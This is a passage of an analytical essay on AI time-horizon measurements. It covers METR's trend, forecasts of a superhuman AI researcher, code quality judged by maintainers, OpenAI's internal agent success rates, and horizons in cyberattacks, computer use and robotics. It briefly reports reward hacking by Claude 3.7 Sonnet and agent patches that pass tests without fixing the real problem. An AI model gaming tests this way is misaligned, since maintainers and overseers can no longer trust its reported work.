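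Better time-horizon data would do little to settle this. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the exact rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of it. He expects the range of tasks AI can do to grow fast enough in most cases, so the outcome depends mainly on running costs, which METR's chart doesn't measure.

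### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) released new forecasts for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's median forecast moved from about 2030 to 2027.

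They read METR's assessment as meaning that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Their own models from August had given this little chance of happening so soon. Even the most aggressive version put the probability of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
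| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its judgment about what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up gained from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

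These methods draw on much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is less significant than it looks. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, several of the dates are too early. The February 2027 date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up in May 2026 to have been 1.2-fold. They investigated why their earlier model had failed but reached no strong conclusion, which is a reason for caution about a version they simply adjusted to match the new estimate.

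Zvi agreed that timelines should shorten but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He pointed out that small differences in how fast an exponential speeds up can greatly change when it reaches a given level.

### From time horizons to automated work

To predict automation from time horizons, a forecaster must choose a success rate and a task length, and neither choice is obvious. The success rate a company needs depends on how easily people can check the work. The AI Futures Project found it just as hard to choose a task length for its automated coder.

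Tadepalli avoids choosing a single length by asking how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths. He assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He also assumes that the amount of work in long tasks follows a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of task length leaves the same fraction of the work in still longer tasks. When the horizon rises from h₀ to h, the share of the remaining human work that is still left for people is:

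share left = (h ÷ h₀)^(−k)

The exponent k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.31, at which each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If the horizon rose from 12 hours to a working month, 3% of the work previously out of reach would remain for people. At 0.52, the low end of his range for k, 25% would remain.

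He estimated k from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that people had completed in timed attempts. METR chose these tasks to test AI systems, and they may not resemble the mix of work at an AI company. METR limited paid attempts to eight hours, so long tasks are probably rarer among the 96 than in real research. That would make the estimate of k too high and the projected automation too fast. The assumption of a sharp cut-off is also wrong for real models.

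A list of the tasks researchers actually do would be a better basis. Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. But it has published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the list in his model.

Gregory Lewis's more basic objection is that capability has no scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Suppose four successive models have horizons of one, two, four and eight hours. Progress speeds up when measured in hours, because each gain is twice as large as the last, but it is steady when measured in doublings. It slows down when measured by success on 15-minute tasks, where, with a typical slope of 0.5, the models score 73%, 82%, 88% and 92%. All three scales put the models in the same order.

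Lewis's objection does not rule out predicting when horizons will reach 167 hours, because that requires only a regular pattern in the measurements, and a horizon in hours is meaningful on its own. The objection matters more for the claim that the pace of progress has doubled, because the size of the speed-up depends on treating every point on Anthropic's version of the ECI as an equal amount of progress. It also affects Tadepalli's assumption that every doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. The trend in horizons looks steady on a logarithmic scale, but the effect of each doubling on real work could still grow or shrink.

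## Do test results predict performance on real software and research work?

METR's tasks resemble programming and research jobs, but their authors prepared them for testing. Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which they differ from most real work:

- A program scores every task, which makes the tasks less open-ended.
- The agent works alone, with no colleagues to coordinate with and no rivals.
- Few tasks require the agent to make a limited resource last.
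- Few tasks punish mistakes heavily.
- The environment hardly changes while the agent works.

Witkin opens his critique with this list and concludes that METR's chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His conclusion would follow if progress on tidy tasks were only weakly related to progress on untidy ones. Kwa and colleagues had already looked for evidence of this.

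Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, involves a limited resource or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance had improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy tasks, and progress on the messier ones showed no sign of levelling off.

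Records of 63 failed runs show that a GPT-4 model from November 2023 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. Agents still had trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given.

A lower score and a slower trend have different consequences for forecasts. If messiness makes every model's horizon four times shorter, the doubling time stays the same. If that time is seven months, models would reach any given horizon on messy tasks 14 months later than on tidy ones. If messiness also slows growth, the delay grows over time.

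The messiness analysis supports a fixed delay, but it covers only a narrow range of tasks and models. Even the messiest tasks in the suite are scored automatically, and the models all date from early 2025 or earlier. Kwa and colleagues don't rule out a much slower trend on the work AI would have to do to automate software engineers' jobs.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

A project's maintainers need a change to pass the tests, but they also need to be able to read it and maintain it for years. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared these two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects.

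The agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then checked some of its submissions by hand for several kinds of defect and found at least one in each, so it counted none as finished. The agent often got the main functionality right, but its code had too few tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written.

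This was a small study of one model. A reader commenting on *METR Research Update*, the LessWrong version of the post, advised against taking the exact numbers seriously and noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for reward hacking. The standard was also strict. Two of the four fixes that human contractors wrote for METR's own code would have failed it too.

METR followed this with a larger study in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (a PR is a pull request). Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by AI, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents that wrote the changes dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025.

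The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Maintainers sometimes reject good work or disagree with one another, so METR also had them review changes written by people and adjusted the result accordingly. Some rejections were about style, but many were for more serious problems. The Decoder reports that the agent often had not fixed the underlying problem. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, daily.dev's short summary of the study, adds that other changes broke unrelated code.

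An agent that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified might therefore write an acceptable fix for only about 30% of the issues. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found that some tests make the opposite error and reject correct fixes for using a function name the test doesn't expect. The two errors partly offset each other in an agent's total score, but that doesn't make the score a better guide to which fixes are good.

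METR does not interpret the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents had no chance to revise their changes in response to comments, as human developers usually do after a rejection. With feedback, the agents might have fixed many of the rejected changes, although the maintainers would have had to spend time writing it.

Rejections on this scale would greatly shorten time horizons. Suppose an agent's log-odds of passing the tests fall by 0.5 each time task length doubles, and reviewers reject a fifth of its passing work at every length. For reviewers to accept half of its work, the agent must then pass the tests 62.5% of the time, which halves its 50% horizon. If reviewers reject a third of its passing work, the horizon falls to less than a quarter of its original length. If they reject half, the agent has no 50% horizon, because reviewers would accept only half of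 its work even if it always passed the tests.

Most of METR's own tasks don't require code that fits into an existing project, so the rejection rate from SWE-bench doesn't directly apply to them. A steady rejection rate would shorten every horizon by the same factor without changing the doubling time, so the trend would be wrong only if the rate changed. According to daily.dev, the study found signs that the quality of agents' work, as judged by maintainers, was improving more slowly than test scores, but this evidence was weaker than the main result.

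### Do developers finish sooner with AI?

METR also measured usefulness directly in a 2025 randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. Tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so a difference in working time should be due to the AI rather than the choice of task. The developers were slower with the AI models of early 2025 than without them.

Those models already had horizons of about an hour. The trial's results are compatible with those horizons because the developers knew their projects well and would have been much faster than METR's contractors. The developers also had to find and fix the kinds of defects that METR later found in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code. Still, reading a one-hour horizon as an hour saved would have been a serious mistake.

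The result is now out of date. In February 2026, METR published data suggesting that newer models do speed developers up. However, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that this kind of trial has become unreliable for two reasons.

Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster. Suppose a developer has eight jobs that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 16 hours to 12, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps two of the jobs that AI speeds up out of the study, AI cuts the remaining work from 12 hours to 10, and the measured saving is only 17%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in its raw data.

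Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. A job that takes a developer an hour alone might take an hour and a half with an agent, but the developer might finish three such jobs at once in that time. Each job looks 50% slower, although the developer gets twice as much done.

METR is changing the design of these studies and trying other methods, such as having a program analyse the records of developers' sessions with coding agents. Until one of them works, the best evidence on how much time agents save is biased by an unknown amount.

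### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies have a different kind of evidence, because their researchers give agents thousands of real requests. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed such requests without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In OpenAI's original method, which it explained in September, an AI agent examined researchers' sessions and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would have taken and left out those with an uncertain outcome. In that earlier data, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

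OpenAI updated the method for November and reported success without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The two reports therefore don't form one series.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could raise or lower the rates. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Research produces many unclear outcomes, and longer tasks probably produce more of them.

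The kind of work mattered more than its length. The next table gives OpenAI's estimates for 1 August to 18 October. The figures for technical questions and for environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
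| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Broader categories show the same pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Many of METR's tasks are software engineering, yet some of the lowest rates at OpenAI are for writing software. This may be because code for a company's own systems has to work with a lot of other code that the agent has never seen. Monitoring a training run, by contrast, can take hours of a person's day without requiring a long series of steps that depend on one another.

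These differences make the rise from 23% to 46% harder to interpret. Suppose researchers first split their requests evenly between monitoring and code for running models, and the average success rate is 52%. If they then shift to 70% monitoring, the average rises to 63% without any improvement in the agents. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The change could also lower the success rate, if researchers who trust the agents more give them harder work.

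Researchers are giving agents more work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents' running time rose elevenfold, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. In October, the median researcher's agent use cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months.

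An agent that fails more than half of its longer tasks can apparently still be very useful, at least when someone catches its failures. But staff complained about agents' research judgment, and TechRadar notes that work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a long time to correct. In interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, though The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's coding agent helped generate important ideas for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

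Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar division in their experiment, where the agent did all the engineering but the research was poor. AI as Normal Technology's summary of that experiment, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, observes that most evaluations that discussions of self-improving AI rely on use narrow tasks with easily checked answers. OpenAI's data cover a wider range of work but include only requests that researchers chose to give to an agent.

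Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The estimate measures Claude's share of all Anthropic's research work, whereas OpenAI's rates cover only tasks that someone delegated.

### Naam's case against the projections

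In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such company data to argue that the best-known projections are badly wrong. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Google published one set of results, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model.

Naam compares these with the 80% horizons that forecasters infer from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam accepts that the charts may correctly describe success on a benchmark. He objects that automatically scored benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, even within computer science, and that forecasters then apply the results to the work of improving AI.

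A 33-fold gap from OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes implies an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours, and no agent has demonstrated one that long on METR's tasks. The last 80% horizon METR measured was about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure, though OpenAI's October agents used newer models and would presumably have done better on METR's tasks. More than half of the 33-fold gap therefore depends on the conversion from index scores, which is uncertain for the newest models.

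The two sides also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on small jobs. Naam allows for up to a tenfold difference and points out that his gaps are larger. OpenAI's September report doesn't specify how well the imagined human knows the work, but that human is probably an insider, since the estimate was made for the company's own researchers.

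In METR's comparison, contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer because they were new to the code, whatever the size of the job. If the same applied at OpenAI, a job that takes an insider 16 minutes would take a newcomer 80 to 109 minutes. The gap to the nine-hour projection would then shrink from a factor of 33 to a factor of five to seven, and the gap to METR's last measurement would shrink to a factor of two or three. This calculation rests on only four small jobs, but it suggests that much of the difference depends on whether an insider or a newcomer does the work.

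Another part comes from tasks that no agent could have completed. Some requests at OpenAI were ambiguous or unsolvable, and sometimes the agent's tools failed. A researcher can send a vague request and clarify it later, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks from the written instructions.

Impossible tasks reduce an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. Suppose 10% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must complete 89% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.5, the impossible requests shorten its 80% horizon by 62% and its 50% horizon by about a quarter. If 20% of requests are impossible, there is no 80% horizon, because the agent would have to complete every possible one. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for impossible requests, and he says other reasonable adjustments would not change his overall conclusions much. He labels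 only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so Google's nine minutes may be too low.

Correcting for all of this would be wrong, however, because vague requests and broken tools are part of real work, and an agent that can't cope with them is less useful. Naam is right that a horizon of several hours on METR's tasks does not mean a company can give its agents several hours of its researchers' work and expect them to finish it. But his data don't show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly.

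### Is the gap constant or growing?

A constant gap would delay the projected horizons without changing their growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach a given horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks about 18 months after reaching it on the benchmark. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon makes up for even a hundredfold gap. But he also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

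OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The calculation below treats every task in a band as if it had the band's middle length (2.8 or 5.7 hours) and draws METR's type of curve through the two points for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 |

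The 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam found, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It would have grown 3.9-fold at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, or 3.1-fold at the 131-day doubling time METR reported in January. The gap between the 50% horizon and METR's trend therefore grew by between a fifth and a half, which is small enough that a change in the mix of tasks could explain it.

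The 50% figures are more reliable here because they are closer to the task lengths that were measured. The 80% figures require extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. If October's success rate for the longer band had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under 10 minutes. In both cases, the 50% horizon would stay between 126 and 139 minutes. Naam's estimate should be more reliable than this one because he worked from OpenAI's monthly results.

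The agents may have kept improving even if the 80% horizon did stall. Success on the longest tasks rose from 13% to 35%, the largest relative gain, which makes the curve shallower and holds the 80% horizon down. If researchers also began sending vaguer requests as they came to rely on agents, more tasks of every length would fail for reasons unrelated to length. But a company that needs dependable results would find that agents had improved very little for its purposes, whatever the reason for the stall.

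Google's single set of results can't show a trend, and METR's finding that AI has probably sped up Anthropic's research doesn't give a time horizon for real tasks. On present evidence, the gap between the benchmark and company work is large at both the 50% and 80% success rates. It is growing slowly, if at all, at 50%, and perhaps quickly at 80%. OpenAI could measure how the gap changes by keeping a fixed sample of researchers' requests from March, with the code as it stood then, and running each new agent on it.

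## Do results from software carry over to other kinds of work?

The evidence is clearly against the idea that an AI system has the same time horizon in other fields as on software tasks. It somewhat favours the idea that horizons in other fields are much shorter but double about as often. For example, if a system has a time horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks, a law firm can't infer that it will also complete half of the legal research tasks that take a lawyer 12 hours, but the firm has some reason to expect that AI will get there after a delay. Both ideas assume that tasks become harder for AI as they take people longer, which holds much better in some fields than in others.

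In his interview with Filan, METR's David Rein gave a reason to expect some carry-over. He said that if developers' training methods are general, applying them to fields other than programming may be mostly a matter of commercial effort. He called this the "sketchiest" of METR's reasons for testing software, and accepted that METR's results may overestimate what AI can do in other fields, because developers have concentrated on programming.

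### Using a computer by sight

METR's Thomas Kwa and a co-author, Cheng, compared time horizons across fields in July 2025. According to METR's summary, horizons in other fields showed similar exponential growth but were at different levels. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, cites the study's result for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software and reasoning but were growing at similar rates.

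The 40- to 100-fold gap between software and computer-use horizons is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons in both fields double every seven months, computer use is 3.1 to 3.9 years behind software. If they double every 3.6 months, the doubling time in METR's latest update, it is 1.6 to 2 years behind.

A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of roughly one to three minutes in computer use. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* gives consistent figures for OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. The tasks took people a median of 112 seconds, and the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%, so their 50% horizon was probably somewhat under two minutes. People scored only about 73%, which suggests some of the systems' failures came from unclear or faulty tasks.

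These figures are for models that are several generations old. The gap may have narrowed or widened since, depending on how much effort developers have put into computer use compared with programming.

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. At the long end, Epoch AI gives the example of AI systems quickly finding information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR wouldn't count this as a long task because the work is easily divided. If it did count, the same model could have a horizon of days for searching and two minutes for clicking.

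### Cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies METR's method to cyberattacks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The agent gets access to a self-contained target system and has to find and exploit a weakness in it, for example by working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task and focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

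In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon for software had doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above AISI's trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend.

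The tasks were almost too easy to measure these two models. Only six take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and also on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but those results understate what the models can do. Some of the growth in the horizon may come from models using fewer tokens rather than learning to carry out harder attacks.

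AISI warns that its tasks cover only some of the abilities a real attack requires. It also tests agents on longer attacks against simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. But nobody was defending these networks, and the agents started with access to them. AISI therefore draws no conclusion about how well the models would do against defended, real-world systems.

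The close match with METR's doubling time is only modest evidence that growth rates carry over. Hacking is similar to programming, METR's own suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and a program can usually check whether an attack has worked.

The horizon's length varies a lot even within cybersecurity. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reported a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models in June 2025, doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026. But Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a horizon of about three hours for two models released that month, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Lyptus worked with ten professional security experts and gave the models two million tokens per task, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

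Lyptus's horizon is ten times as long as Peters's trend predicts, but its doubling time since 2024 is close to his, at 5.7 months. Differences in tasks and methods probably explain most of the gap. For instance, Peters lists single-shot testing as one limitation of his study.

### One model, several horizons

*WeirdML time horizons* applies the method to 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one, the model has to train a program to recognise a shape, such as a star or a pentagon, from points scattered among random noise. The benchmark's author could not afford to time people, so he had four AI models estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on every problem. The estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Based on these estimates, the horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months.

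The author had also estimated the human times for three of the problems before seeing the AI models' guesses. These estimates were a third of the models' for the easiest score and an eighth for the hardest. Correcting all the human times to match made the horizons three to eight times shorter, but the doubling time only rose to 5.7 months.

Three studies have measured Claude Opus 4.6 on different tasks:

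| Tasks | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (Lyptus) | about 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| Mostly software (METR) | 12 hours | 4.3 months since 2023 |
| Unusual machine-learning problems (*WeirdML time horizons*) | 38 hours | 4.8 months since 2023 |

Across the three suites, the longest horizon is about 13 times the shortest, but the slowest doubling time is only a third longer than the fastest. Some of the difference in horizons comes from how each study set human times and token limits, not from the kind of work. In all three suites, an agent does most tasks by writing code or commands, so the similar doubling times don't show how fast AI is improving at other kinds of work, such as negotiation.

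WeirdML also gives a reason to doubt that human time measures difficulty consistently. The author calculated GPT-5's horizon separately for low and high target scores, and it was shorter for the high ones. This means that when a low and a high score were estimated to take a person equally long, GPT-5 was less likely to reach the high one. The author suggests that one problem may need a lot of routine code while another needs a short program and a clever idea. Both could take a person a day, but AI has a large advantage on the routine one. Errors in those time estimates could also explain part of the difference between the horizons.

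Similar doubts apply to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing programs. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) finds that time horizons are useful for ranking models on these problems, but that their values depend on whose times serve as the human baseline, which problems are included and which attempts are available for each model.

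The choice of tasks had an even larger effect in a test of how well models answer without first writing out their reasoning. The Think Fast suite contains 37 benchmarks for this, most of which ask for a short answer. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left the researchers who tested it with too few failures on long tasks to fit a reliable curve. They tried several ways around this:

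| Benchmarks used for GPT-6 Astra | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours |
| Short-answer benchmarks, without those it had saturated | 9 minutes |
| All 31, plus ten imaginary benchmarks that it always fails | 19 minutes |

The imaginary tasks would take people between 2 and 96 hours. The researchers thought the true horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but that range depends on their assumption that Astra would fail all of these tasks. Astra might well complete some of the two-hour ones.

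Even without imaginary tasks, Astra's horizon depends on which benchmarks are averaged. On the benchmarks it had not saturated, its horizon ranged from about 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to more than two and a half hours for spotting sabotage in another agent's actions. Astra would therefore look much weaker at working without written reasoning if the suite had more puzzles, and much stronger if it had more monitoring tasks.

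### Why software may be a special case

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes the success of AI agents in software to four conditions:

- Code and commands are text, which language models can read and write directly.
- Compilers and tests check results quickly and cheaply.
- Programmers have published code and discussed it online for decades. OpenAI trained its early Codex model on code from 54 million public projects.
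- Developers can copy a software environment thousands of times, run the copies at once and reset them after each attempt.

Automatic checks are especially important for reinforcement learning. The review cites AI researcher Jason Wei's proposed rule that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify.

The same conditions make work easy to test. A program that checks answers can be used both to train a model and to score a benchmark, so the fields with the most time-horizon data are probably among those where AI improves fastest. Even a comparison across many fields uses only tasks that somebody has found a way to score, so similar growth rates on those tasks don't rule out slower growth on the rest. Faster progress on easily scored work would fit Epoch AI's finding of acceleration on measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and the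 poor results on METR's tests of judgment.

The explanation fits growth rates less well. If automatic checks and cheap environments drive training, horizons should be shorter and grow more slowly where these are less available. In computer use, horizons were far shorter but grew at a similar rate.

One possible reason is that computer use lacks only some of the conditions. The agent works with pixels and clicks instead of text, but developers can still copy the whole operating system, and a program can often check whether the right file or setting has changed. Training can then work almost as it does in software, from a lower starting point. A field without automatic checks could show a different pattern. Designing three-dimensional scenes is closer to such a field, because an image can look convincing even when objects are in the wrong place. AI's ability lags there, according to the review,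 which doesn't give a growth rate.

### Professional work

Most office work also lacks automatic checks, although much of it is done on a computer. GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. According to Tadepalli, experts reported how long the tasks took them and reviewers checked the times.

A horizon calculated from these times would not be directly comparable with METR's. People may misremember how long their work took. The experts also presumably reported times for work they knew well, whereas METR times newcomers. A two-hour task on GDPval may therefore correspond to a much longer one on METR's scale.

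Expert graders can replace automatic checks, at a much higher cost per attempt. But METR notes that most jobs also involve working with other people. A fixed set of written tasks can't include a client who changes the request halfway through or a colleague who forgets to send the figures. Good results on expert-graded tasks would therefore show that AI can do well without automatic checks, but not that it can do the jobs the tasks come from.

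### Robots

Robots lack all four of software's advantages. Cameras show only part of a scene, and they can't show how heavy an object is or how firmly the robot is holding it. Data are scarce. Collecting the 350 hours of robot movement in DROID, a well-known dataset, took 50 people a year. Each real attempt takes time and may break something, and often a person has to put everything back afterwards.

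These conditions are not all that matters, because some of GPT-6 Astra's general ability carried over to controlling robots, a field with few of software's advantages. Nobody had trained Astra specifically on the tasks it was tested on. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, a model from the previous generation scored 0.88%. Astra scored 22.48% with the same controls, more than any of the 40 publicly listed systems trained for this kind of work. On RoboLab, another simulated benchmark, Astra scored 66.3%, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised system.

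*Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, which collects these results, notes that Astra sometimes had help that the specialised systems lacked, such as written step-by-step instructions for the task. Simulation also offers much of the convenience of software. A program can look up where every object is and reset the scene instantly, and many simulators pause while the model computes its next action.

Results are much worse without these aids. In one simulated test on city routes, eight models completed 19.8% of the hardest routes safely when the simulation paused for them, but only 0.7% when it kept running. On three simulated benchmarks that had a wider range of tasks or required more exploration, the best models succeeded only 17 to 23% of the time. In a test with a real robot arm, agents took about 30 minutes on tasks that take a person 20 seconds.

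An experiment on RoboDojo tested the effect of automatic checks more directly. Researchers stopped the agents' tools from showing whether a task had succeeded, so the agents had to decide for themselves when they were done. One system's average score fell from 83.2 to 63.5, and another's fell from 42.0 to 26.1. The tasks were the same, so checks seem to matter when an agent is working as well as when developers are training it. However, the experiment covered only ten tasks, with 50 attempts in all.

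Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty for robots. The review recommends stating how long a skilled person would need for a robot's task, as METR does for software. But people walk, balance and adjust their grip with little thought, and these things are hard for robots. Astra scored 92.1% on a benchmark of tasks that require memory, but it completed none of the 11 movement tasks on another benchmark, RobotWorld. A person can push a plug into a socket in a few seconds and needs several minutes to sort a table full of objects, but a robot that relies on vision alone may fail more often at inserting the plug.

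Most of these results come from preprints that appeared within two months of Astra's release, and the review did not reproduce them. They are also percentages on separate benchmarks, not time horizons. The rise from 0.88% to 22.48% on RoboDojo covers only two models, too few to show whether robots are improving at a steady rate or made a single jump.
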